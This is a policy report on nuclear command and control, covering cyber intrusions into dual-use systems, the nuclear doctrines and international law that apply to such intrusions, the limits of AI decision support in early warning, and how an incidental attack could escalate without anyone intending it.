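# Cyber red lines for dual-use systems and the governance of AI in nuclear command

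## Nuclear command, shared systems and cyber intrusions

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of a nuclear attack, support the decision whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry orders to the forces. Much of the equipment, including satellites, radars, telephone lines and power supplies, also serves conventional forces or civilians. A hacker who enters one of these systems for an ordinary military or intelligence purpose may therefore end up inside something on which a nuclear deterrent depends. Governments have to decide whether to declare in advance which intrusions would bring a serious response, and how to word such a declaration. They also have to decide what limits to place on artificial intelligence (AI) that helps people detect, interpret or respond to an attack.

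The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command systems than other nuclear powers do, so the open literature mostly describes American practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that the United States has 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a projection that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Nobody designed these systems as a whole, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace them from a line of Arctic radars that the United States and Canada completed in 1957, through missile-warning radars in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s, to the last significant upgrade in the 1980s. Russia has a system of similar age and size. China's is simpler and newer, according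 to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, while India and Pakistan concentrate command near their political centres, which raises concern about single points of failure.

### From warning to order

American infrared satellites detect the heat from a large missile's engines soon after lift-off. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how ground stations then process the data and send it to North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams give their commanders an initial judgement of how confident they are that an attack is under way. At this point they cannot tell whether the missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead,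 because warning sensors do not distinguish between the two.

Radar provides a separate check on infrared detection. Five radar sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, can detect missiles in mid-flight at a range of about 3,000 miles. An intercontinental missile comes within range roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. The military calls the combination of infrared and radar "dual phenomenology", meaning that the assessment draws on two independent sources that work by different physical principles. A fault that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor is unlikely to produce a matching radar track at the same moment. However, if both streams of data pass through the same network or software, one fault there can spoil both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

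While the data come in, officials assemble by telephone and video. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, said the process builds from the bottom up. Duty officers consult advisers and intelligence, more senior people join, and eventually someone connects the president. If a massive attack seemed to come without warning, the commanders would probably bring the president in at once. This emergency conference deals with what is happening and how the country might respond. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, it becomes a decision conference, with a formal procedure for choosing, authenticating and transmitting an order. The decision is the president's alone. A companion paper on launch authority from the Congressional Research Service explains that neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order, although officers must refuse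 an illegal one.

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", that contains a book of prepared strike options. Knight-Boyle writes that it also holds secure communications equipment, but the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* states that it does not. To give an order, the president proves his or her identity with a code printed on a card. The command centre then converts the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which names the strike plan and the launch time and contains the codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take one minute. Crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine-launched missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

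A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. In *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, Lewis allows 12 minutes for launching a response from submarines and two for launching one from land. Subtracting these from the 30 minutes leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for detection, assessment, briefing and choice. Estimates of the president's share of that time vary. The Congressional Research Service reports a figure of less than ten minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, allows two to three at best.

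These numbers deserve some caution because they are reconstructions by outsiders and former officials, and the published timelines rely on one another. Knight-Boyle cites the Congressional Research Service for the ten-minute figure and takes several of the technical times from Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. The numbers also cover only the case in which the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Bombers can take off early and submarines at sea may survive an attack, so the president could choose to wait. In a crisis that builds slowly, planning and briefings might go on for much longer. But a president might not use that freedom. Blair (2007) thought the procedure pushed hard towards a quick launch and described much of it as "quasi-automatic". Congress was worried enough to order a study, carried out by Chambers,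 Warden and colleagues, of ways to give the president more time.

### Five functions and the always/never requirement

US doctrine divides the work of nuclear command into five functions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a retired Air Force general, sets out the official definitions:

- *Situation monitoring* is the collection, assessment and sharing of information about forces, possible targets and world events. Satellite and radar warning falls here.
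- *Planning* is the development and modification of plans for using nuclear weapons.
- *Decision-making* is the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using them.
- *Force direction* is the carrying out of the decision, which includes orders to stop an operation or to disable weapons.
- *Force management* is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of the forces.

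Most of this work goes on every day in peacetime. Planning, for instance, begins with written guidance from the president, which passes through the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to planners who match weapons to targets. Lawyers review the options along the way. Strategic Command can also build a small new option during a crisis, but a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take too long. Cortino and Murphy add that the divisions between functions would become less distinct under pressure, as leaders and operators try to reconcile conflicting reports in limited time. The list is still useful for judging proposals, because a rule that covers only the launch decision leaves out the other four functions, and errors in any of them can reach the president.

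Nuclear command systems have to meet what specialists call the always/never requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and they must never go off by accident or without that order. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that these two demands conflict. Keeping weapons ready to fire at a moment's notice makes them easier to fire by mistake, but putting them behind many locks makes it easier for an enemy to destroy or disable them before anyone can use them.

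The procedure for launching US land-based missiles has a bit of both. The two officers of a launch crew must check the codes and turn their keys together. But five crews share each squadron of 50 missiles, and only two crews need to vote for a launch, so the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. The locks and codes guard against accidents and unauthorised people, but not against a properly authenticated order that a president gives because of false information. Protection against such an order depends on the quality of the warning data and on the people who question it.

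### Two meanings of dual-use

Writers on this subject use "dual-use" in two senses. One describes a system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. An early-warning satellite, for example, detects launches of long-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but it also detects conventional launches, which gives missile defences more time to react. A state fighting a conventional war would therefore have a military reason to blind the satellite, and doing so would also remove part of its opponent's nuclear warning. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which the US military hardened to keep working in a nuclear war, also carry communications for both kinds of force. Saltini and colleagues quote a 2015 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, that most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions.

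A system may also be dual-use because the military shares it with civilians, as with a power grid that supplies both a town and the missile base next to it. The American network relies partly on commercial infrastructure, and Cortino and Murphy mention that some of its links are simple phone lines. The Pentagon has also looked to commercial systems for future improvements. Someone who breaks into a shared system may not know that the military uses it. A criminal who locks up a telephone company's computers for ransom, for example, could unintentionally cut a military circuit.

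Analysts use the term "entanglement" for the dependence of nuclear and non-nuclear forces on the same systems. An attack on one kind of force can therefore harm the other, and the victim may have trouble telling which the attacker was targeting.

### What the victim of an intrusion can observe

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not it causes damage. Intruders have different aims, and defenders have to infer them from the traces intruders leave.

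| Type | What the intruder does | What the victim can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copies information and leaves the system running | Often nothing; otherwise unfamiliar logins, software or outgoing data |
| Prepositioning | Gains and keeps access so as to disrupt the system later | Much the same traces, sometimes with dormant code that has no use except to do damage |
| Disruption | Stops or slows a sensor, a link or a computer | An outage, which a technical fault or an accident might also explain |
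| Corruption of data | Changes what the system stores, displays or transmits | Readings that look normal and are wrong; the error shows only against an independent source |

Espionage and prepositioning are the hardest pair to separate because an intruder who plans to break a system later must first study it, and during that time behaves like a spy. Lindsay points out that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target and a good deal of intelligence beforehand. The intruder cannot easily offer reassurance, because most operations depend on keeping secret access over a long period. A state that reveals its access loses it, since the victim will patch or rearrange the network. By contrast, a nuclear threat deters only an opponent who knows about it. Intruders also try to make attribution difficult, which means establishing who carried out an intrusion and on whose orders.

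Different types of intrusion threaten different halves of the always/never requirement for nuclear command. Disrupting a communications link threatens the "always" because an order might not get through. False data in a warning system might prompt an order that nobody should have given, which threatens the "never", but could also hide a real attack.

It is uncertain how easy such attacks would be. Lindsay stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to NC3 and control it covertly. Knight-Boyle considers the older equipment largely safe from cyberattack because it was not connected to the internet, and expects exposure to grow as modern digital systems replace it. Interest in such attacks dates back at least to the Cold War, when, according to Lindsay, a US programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare and information operations to degrade Soviet control of both nuclear and conventional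 forces. US law now requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack.

### Three kinds of software, and how to weigh an alarm

"AI" covers kinds of software that work and fail in different ways. Rule-based automation follows instructions a programmer has written, which could include raising an alert if the heat reading exceeds a set level in several successive images. Engineers can read and test such a rule, but it tends to fail when something happens that the programmer did not foresee. Automation of this general sort is not new in air and missile warning. The US military was already linking command centres through one of the first computer networks in the 1950s.

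Developers train a machine-learning classifier on many labelled examples, such as images with and without a mobile missile launcher, rather than writing out its rule themselves. The training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The classifier then sorts new images into the same categories, usually with a score attached. The computer-vision models in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that dates from 2017, are of this kind. A classifier is reliable to the extent that new cases resemble its training examples. This is a problem for nuclear warning, because there are no examples from a real nuclear missile attack to train on.

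Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next, which they learn to do from very large collections of writing. Users can ask them for a summary of intelligence reports, a reading of an adversary's motives or a list of possible responses, and the answer will be fluent whether or not it is right. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that these models were still too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. He was even more worried about agents, programs that can take a series of actions across networks without a person approving each one.

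Any of these can form part of decision support, meaning software that selects, combines, interprets or ranks information and options for a human decision-maker. That person is a safeguard only if willing to doubt the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should prompt doubt, is likely to be worst when time is short. Shanahan also describes a less visible route, in which an analyst outside nuclear command uses a language model for a routine assessment, that assessment feeds into another, and the officials who read the result do not know that AI was involved.

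Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much an alarm should change someone's mind. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if there is an attack than if there is none. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 100. On a quiet day, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the alarm raises the odds of an attack to 1 to 10. In a severe crisis, with prior odds of 1 to 10, the same alarm raises them to 10 to 1. A second sensor justifies multiplying again by its own ratio only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

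### Why the evidence is indirect

No cyber intrusion has led to the use of a nuclear weapon, so researchers have no cases to compare. Secrecy hides much of the other evidence that would help, including whether AI is already in use. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, while Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration had begun. Researchers also cannot build a copy of the system and experiment on it. Shanahan thinks no existing model or simulation captures the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis, and he calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

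Researchers rely on several kinds of partial evidence. Published doctrine shows what governments want others to believe about their intentions, which may differ from what they would do. Theory can explain how an intrusion might lead to escalation, but not how often it would. The record of real intrusions and false alarms involves officials with real responsibilities, but it is short, includes only cases that became public, and contains none that ended in nuclear use. In wargames and surveys, researchers can change one condition at a time and see how people's choices shift, though participants know that nobody will die. Simulations with language models are cheap to run many times, but they directly measure only the models' behaviour, so any conclusion about human leaders needs a further argument.

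## What doctrine and law say about cyberattacks

Published doctrine is the most accessible of these kinds of evidence. Governments use it to tell opponents, allies and their own officials what might lead them to use nuclear weapons. Specialists call such statements declaratory policy. The main public statements from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan do not name a cyber intrusion as a ground for nuclear use, but some are worded broadly enough to include one. How broad a statement is depends on drafting details, such as whether it lists targets or describes effects, and whether it requires actual damage.

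### The American reviews of 2018 and 2022

US administrations have usually set out their nuclear policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* restated the familiar position that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It added that these circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

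The passage is mainly a list of targets. Apart from the word "significant", it sets no condition on the attack's effect on a warning or command system, the means used, or what the attacker knows. A missile that destroys a radar station and software that freezes its displays could both qualify. A state that blinded an early-warning satellite to protect its own conventional missiles would have attacked a listed target, even if it had never considered nuclear war. The department did not define "attack", so it is unclear whether an intruder who copies files from a warning network has attacked it. The department also left the list open-ended and used the word "could", which commits a president to nothing. Later in the document, in the strategy for Russia, the department noted that strategic attacks "could now include attacks against U.S. NC3", and used this to argue for a wider choice of limited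 nuclear options.

When officials presented the review, the Pentagon's policy chief, John Rood, declined to discuss hypothetical cases such as a massive cyberattack, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018), a news report of the briefing. Air & Space Forces Magazine concluded in *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* that a debilitating cyberattack, or one that badly damaged the power grid, might lead to a nuclear response.

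Four years later the Biden administration dropped the list. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says that nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack and also "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". An official summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022), confirmed that these include attacks by non-nuclear means, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) read the word "strategic" in the same way. The test had moved from the target of an attack to its effect. Under the 2022 wording an intrusion into a command network matters only if its consequences are grave enough, so one that leaves the network working would seem to fall outside the range. But the department never listed the contingencies within that range. Neither review would tell a planner in Moscow or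 Beijing whether disabling a single relay station was among them, though the 2018 review at least indicated that the subject was sensitive.

The department had considered two stricter policies, no first use and "sole purpose" (a declaration that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack). It rejected both on the grounds that competitors were acquiring non-nuclear weapons able to do strategic-level damage, although it kept sole purpose as a long-term goal. While the department treated ambiguity about its own threshold as useful, in the same document it worried about the vagueness of other countries' policies and warned that US forces might "unknowingly cross a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold for adversary nuclear use". It also observed that cyber operations lack the shared experience and settled norms that help states judge each other's moves.

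It is hard to establish which of the two texts is in force in late 2026. The 2022 review was the last formal one, as the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) notes. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defence for policy, told senators that he did not plan another and called the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The United States (2026) told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that its latest published policy was in the National Security Strategy and the 2026 National Defense Strategy. Neither contains much on the subject. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reproduces a one-sentence nuclear passage from the security strategy,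 about wanting a robust deterrent and missile defences, and prints a summary of the 2018 review beside it. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* (2026) found that the defence strategy also had little on nuclear posture, apart from a new emphasis on "escalation management" and a vow never to be open to nuclear blackmail.

The administration has begun a less formal "nuclear strategy review". Colby and the head of Strategic Command previewed it in August 2026, and *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that both said declaratory policy would stay the same. The review is to recommend more options for limited nuclear use and to feed into the president's employment guidance, the instructions from which planners work. Colby said the public will not see it, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Officials have not said which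 declaratory text will stay in force. Colby's remark to the senators suggests the 2018 wording, which would put warning and command systems back on the published list, but praise at a hearing does not formally readopt it.

### Russia's clause on retaliation

Russia first published its principles of nuclear deterrence in June 2020. The state news agency, TASS (2020), listed four conditions for nuclear use. Three were a ballistic missile launch, the use of weapons of mass destruction, and conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence. The fourth was an enemy's "impact" on critical state or military installations whose failure would disrupt nuclear retaliation.

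On 19 November 2024, President Putin replaced this text with a new *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024). The change that attracted most attention was to the condition about conventional war. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* reports that a threat to "the very existence of the state" became a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and that the condition now also covers Belarus. Russia also added a condition about massed aircraft, cruise missiles and drones crossing its border. The clause that bears on cyber operations hardly changed. In the English version, it now covers "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure", if disabling those elements would disrupt the response of the nuclear forces. "Elements of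 infrastructure" describes a network better than "installations" did, but the wording of a translation is weak evidence of a change in meaning.

The clause requires only that the adversary's action *affect* an element of infrastructure whose *disablement* would disrupt retaliation. Taken literally, it does not require the intruder to have disabled anything. Prepositioning in a network that carries launch orders might be enough, if planting dormant code counts as affecting the network. Copying data from it probably would not be, though defenders may be unable to tell the two apart.

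The Russian drafters also chose a different kind of test from the American one of 2018, based on a system's role in retaliation. An intrusion that wrecks a defence ministry's payroll computers would not meet the test, however costly the damage, while one that affects the civilian power supply of a missile base might. The American list includes warning systems whether or not the country could retaliate without them. An opponent would find the Russian test harder to apply, since it would need to know how Russian retaliation works, which Russia keeps secret.

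Two points in the text are also unclear. Paragraph 18, where Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons, mentions only weapons of mass destruction and conventional aggression. The infrastructure clause is in paragraph 19, among conditions that "enable the possibility" of use, and it is unclear whether that clause alone could justify nuclear use. Two other conditions depend on "reliable data" about an attack from the air or space. Russia does not explain what makes data reliable, and someone who corrupted a warning system could fabricate data showing such an attack.

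The 2024 principles do not mention cyber operations, so whether the clause covers them is a matter of interpretation. In War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*, written after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo cite two specialists on the equivalent clause in the 2020 version. Cynthia Roberts thought it likely that the clause covered cyberattacks on command and control, and Dmitry Stefanovich reported a wide consensus among Russian experts that it did. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo add that in March 2022, when hackers claimed to have shut down the control centre of Russia's space agency, Russia denied the claim but warned that a cyberattack on its satellites would justify war. The warning specified the means and target of an attack more clearly than the doctrine does, but it was vaguer about the response, since war need not be nuclear.

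### Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan

British policy, which the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 left unchanged, allows for nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies. The government is "deliberately ambiguous about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would act. The policy addresses cyber operations only indirectly. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT, but reserves the right to review the promise if emerging technologies come to have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons.

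France builds its doctrine around "vital interests", which only the president may define. Its National Strategic Review of July 2025 commits France to protecting them against state aggression in any form, "whether nuclear or otherwise", which does not exclude cyberattacks. In March 2026 President Macron said of these interests: "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be." France is more specific about its response. It may first carry out a single nuclear strike, which it would not repeat, to warn an aggressor that the conflict has changed in kind.

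China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 repeats the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which the 2019 defence white paper applied to "any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, this rules out nuclear retaliation for any cyber operation, including one that disables China's command network. American officials question how long the policy will last, and in 2022 the Pentagon thought a larger arsenal might allow Beijing to consider limited first use. The pledge would be hardest to apply if an intrusion looked like the start of a nuclear strike, because Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the other side had already begun a nuclear attack.

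India's main public statement of its nuclear doctrine dates from January 2003. It promises massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. It also pledges no first use, but keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack. It does not cover cyber operations. Pakistan has never published a full doctrine and rejects no first use. The closest it has come to listing its conditions for nuclear use was a 2002 interview that Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran its nuclear planning staff, gave to two Italian physicists. He described four situations: India conquers a large part of Pakistan, destroys a large part of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or destabilises it politically. A sustained cyberattack on banks and electricity could arguably contribute to the third or fourth, but none of the four specifically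 concerns the nuclear command system.

| Text | Target | Effect required | Attacker's intent | Response named | Is an intrusion without damage covered? | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Population, infrastructure, nuclear forces, command, warning | "Significant" | Not mentioned | Nuclear use "could" be considered | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "attack" | Other targets; how serious is significant |
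| United States, 2022 | None listed | "Strategic effect" | Not mentioned | Nuclear weapons "may" play a role in deterrence | Probably not | Which attacks are in the "narrow range" |
| Russia, 2020 and 2024 | State or military infrastructure needed for retaliation | Action affects it; its loss would disrupt retaliation | Not mentioned | Nuclear use becomes possible | Possibly, on a literal reading | What "affecting" means; which systems qualify |
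| Britain, 2025 | Britain and NATO allies | "Extreme circumstances" | Not mentioned | Nuclear use considered | Very unlikely | Timing, method and scale, by design |
| France, 2025 and 2026 | Vital interests | None stated | State aggression | Optional warning strike, then unacceptable damage | Unlikely, but not excluded | What the vital interests are |
| China, 2019 and 2025 | Not applicable | Nuclear attack | Not mentioned | Nuclear retaliation only | No | When a nuclear attack has begun |
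| India, 2003 | Indian territory, or Indian forces anywhere | Nuclear attack, or major biological or chemical attack | Not mentioned | Massive retaliation to nuclear attack; nuclear option for the others | No | What counts as a "major" attack |
| Pakistan, 2002 interview | Territory, armed forces, economy, political order | Large-scale loss or breakdown | Hostile Indian action | Nuclear use | No | Almost everything; no official text |

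These documents say almost nothing about intent, which matters most for systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Nothing in them would excuse a state that enters such a system for a conventional purpose. They also say little about attribution. The Pentagon asserted in 2018 that it could identify aggressors, and France confines its threat to states, but none of the texts specifies how sure a government must be about who was responsible before it acts.

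### When a cyber operation counts as force

International law determines what a state is entitled to do, whatever its doctrine says it might do. Two provisions of the UN Charter set the thresholds. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter doesn't define "use of force" or "armed attack". In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that they differ from lesser ones in their "scale and effects". On this view, the victim of a minor use of force has suffered a legal wrong but may not respond with armed force. The United States disagrees and holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

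The court added in an advisory opinion of 1996 that these provisions apply whatever weapon a state uses, which is why lawyers can extend them to software. The best-known attempt is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Michael Schmitt, in which a group of legal experts restated existing law for cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia sponsored the work, but it is neither NATO policy nor binding on anyone. The experts borrowed the court's phrase. A cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify, and an armed attack when they are graver still. They suggested eight factors that states were likely to weigh:

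- how severe the consequences are, which is the most important factor
- how soon they appear
- how directly they follow from the operation
- how far the operation intrudes into protected systems
- whether anyone can measure the effects
- whether the operation has a military character
- how deeply a state is involved
- whether international law generally permits acts of that type

Operations that kill people or wreck equipment are the easiest to classify. The experts agreed, for example, that the Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, amounted to a use of force, although they disagreed over whether it was also an armed attack. They also disagreed about how to classify an operation that crashes a major stock exchange but causes no physical damage. An intrusion that blinds a warning satellite for an hour would be similarly hard to classify. Nobody dies and the satellite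 recovers, so a lawyer who looks for physical harm would find very little, but one who gives weight to the target's military character and the importance of the interest at stake might reach a different conclusion.

Some governments hold that a cyber operation can be a use of force without causing physical damage. The French defence ministry argued in a 2019 legal paper that such an operation may qualify, depending on who carried it out, how far it penetrated and what it targeted. One of its examples, penetrating military systems to compromise French defence capabilities, closely matches prepositioning in a nuclear command network.

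Prepositioning also raises the question of when self-defence may begin. Most of the Tallinn experts accepted that a state may act against an imminent armed attack. They compared malware that will trigger itself under conditions likely to arise with a naval mine in a shipping lane, which is dangerous before a ship hits it. If the malware instead waits for a remote command, the victim may act only once the owner has decided to attack and the victim would lose its chance to defend itself by waiting any longer. No attack is imminent if the owner is only acquiring the ability to attack one day. The test is sensible, but it depends on knowing whether a foreign government has decided to attack, and the code is poor evidence of that.

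When a state has the right to self-defence, its response must be necessary and proportionate, but it need not be a cyber operation. A nuclear response would also have to comply with the law of war, which the Pentagon's 2022 review accepts as governing nuclear weapons. In its 1996 opinion, the court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break that law, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The British and American formulas use almost the same words as the court.

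### NATO, the UN norm and espionage

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. At their Wales summit in 2014, NATO leaders declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke it, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might amount to an armed attack in certain circumstances, and the alliance's 2022 Strategic Concept repeated the point. Similarly, the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* would count related incidents from the same source together if their combined effects were large enough. This approach helps against an opponent who deliberately keeps each operation small, but it also makes the threshold harder for that opponent to see, because the intrusion that crosses it may be no worse than earlier ones.

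NATO has not published a figure for the deaths, costs or days of disruption that would lead it to invoke Article 5 over a cyberattack. Even if it did invoke Article 5, each ally would take "such action as it deems necessary", which could be sanctions, technical help or armed force. Max Smeets, a specialist in cyber conflict, said "The rules are fuzzy" in *Tripwire for Real War?* (Bajak, 2022), which reported on this uncertainty shortly before the invasion of Ukraine.

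No arms control treaty limits state hacking, but a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, and all UN members have since endorsed them. Under one norm, states should not conduct cyber activity, contrary to their obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public". This wording covers a power grid or telephone network that nuclear command shares with civilians, but not a satellite that carries only military traffic, unless one stretches the idea of a public service. An intruder who only looks around does not breach the norm, because it covers only activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its use. The norm is not legally binding and carries no penalty.

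Espionage also falls below all these thresholds because it causes none of the destruction, injury or loss of service that the scale-and-effects test measures. No general rule of international law forbids peacetime espionage, and most states practise it. The Tallinn experts concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method may be, for instance if the spy's tools damage the computers. France holds that unauthorised penetration of its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no separate rule against such intrusions exists for cyberspace. Even on the French view, a violation of sovereignty justifies protest, expulsions or limited countermeasures, but not war.

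An intrusion into launch communications may therefore fall well short of an armed attack under the *Tallinn Manual* and still meet a published condition for considering nuclear use. The legal test depends mostly on what an operation has done. A government that finds a foreign program in its launch communications is worried about what the program could do, and the Russian clause covers that concern.

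### How far declared policy predicts decisions

Declared policy shows an opponent which systems a government wants left alone, and changes between editions show which worries are growing. It may also bind officials to some extent. Paragraph 7 of the Russian principles makes them obligatory for every government body involved in deterrence, although the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and can revise the text. Governments compromise when they draft red lines. According to a commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, they do not want to appear to permit everything below the line, but fear they will not be believed if they draw it too widely.

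The published text is only part of the policy, however. Dave Johnson, who has studied the 2020 Russian document, finds it unbelievable that a state would publish its real guidance for using nuclear weapons. He assumes that Russia, like any other nuclear power, keeps a secret version. American practice supports his view, since the United States keeps its employment guidance separate from its public reviews. A state can change its plans without changing its declaratory policy, as the Pentagon proposes to do in 2026.

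Russia's war in Ukraine allows a rough comparison between Russia's nuclear threats and its actions. Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, counts well over a hundred such threats since February 2022 and notes the gap between them and what Russia has done. PISM, a Polish research institute, judged in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* that the 2024 revision lowered the declared threshold without making nuclear use in that war more likely. The most telling case is Ukraine's physical attacks on Russian strategic bombers. The bombers are part of the force that would carry out nuclear retaliation, so the attacks arguably met the infrastructure clause, but Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Meeting a written condition evidently does not trigger nuclear use automatically. Still, the strikes were small and Russia could see what they had hit, whereas the victim of a cyber intrusion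 might not know how much of its command network still worked. Stulberg also warns against concluding that the threats are empty, because repeated losses like these could convince Moscow that its deterrent was weakening.

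## Why an intrusion could escalate without anyone intending it

A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may not know what the intruder has done or why it broke in. Theorists have described several ways this uncertainty could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which one side escalates a conflict through an act it did not expect to have that effect. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has done much of this work. He starts from what he calls an incidental attack, in which one side in a conventional war attacks a system used by both conventional and nuclear forces, intending to weaken its opponent's conventional forces, and weakens nuclear command as well.

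Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives four reasons why such attacks are becoming more likely and more serious. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, threaten command and warning systems more than they used to. The United States relies more on shared systems, and Russia and China probably do too. The United States also cut spare capacity after the Cold War to save money. Finally, all three countries are developing conventional war plans that include attacks on an opponent's command systems. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) interpret the three countries' doctrines the same way and expect nuclear command to come under threat from the start of a war between great powers.

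Some systems combine nuclear and conventional roles more than others. American early-warning satellites looked only for nuclear-armed missiles until the mid-1980s, according to a passage by Acton quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, but they now help with several conventional tasks. The conventional role of the ground radars is less certain. Russian contributors to a volume from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace name those in Britain, Greenland and Alaska as targets that Russia could hit with non-nuclear weapons, since they support missile defence as well as nuclear warning. But Acton thought in 2019 that only the British radar was likely to help much against conventional missiles, because the others were remote. If he was right, Russia would have little conventional reason to attack the radar in Alaska, at least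 until longer-range conventional missiles enter service.

### Three pressures on the victim

Crisis instability is the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing the ability to use them. Russia and China are the most likely to feel it. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) write in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that both countries fear an American first strike, even a non-nuclear one, and worry that US missile defences could stop the missiles that survived it. Suppose that during a conventional war, American hackers disable a Russian early-warning radar because it also tracks objects in space and so helps Russia attack American satellites. Russian commanders see that they have lost warning but don't know why, and may conclude that a strike on their missiles will follow. To protect the missiles, they send mobile launchers out of their bases and perhaps threaten nuclear use to make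 the Americans stop. American officials see the launchers moving and hear the threats, and may conclude in turn that Russia is preparing to fire first.

Acton and colleagues think Russia might respond to the loss of its warning satellites by beginning the launch sequence for its land-based missiles. This would let it fire them at very short notice if its radars then detected an attack or stopped working. Although China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, American officials who doubt that promise could still mistake the dispersal of Chinese missiles for preparation to launch them.

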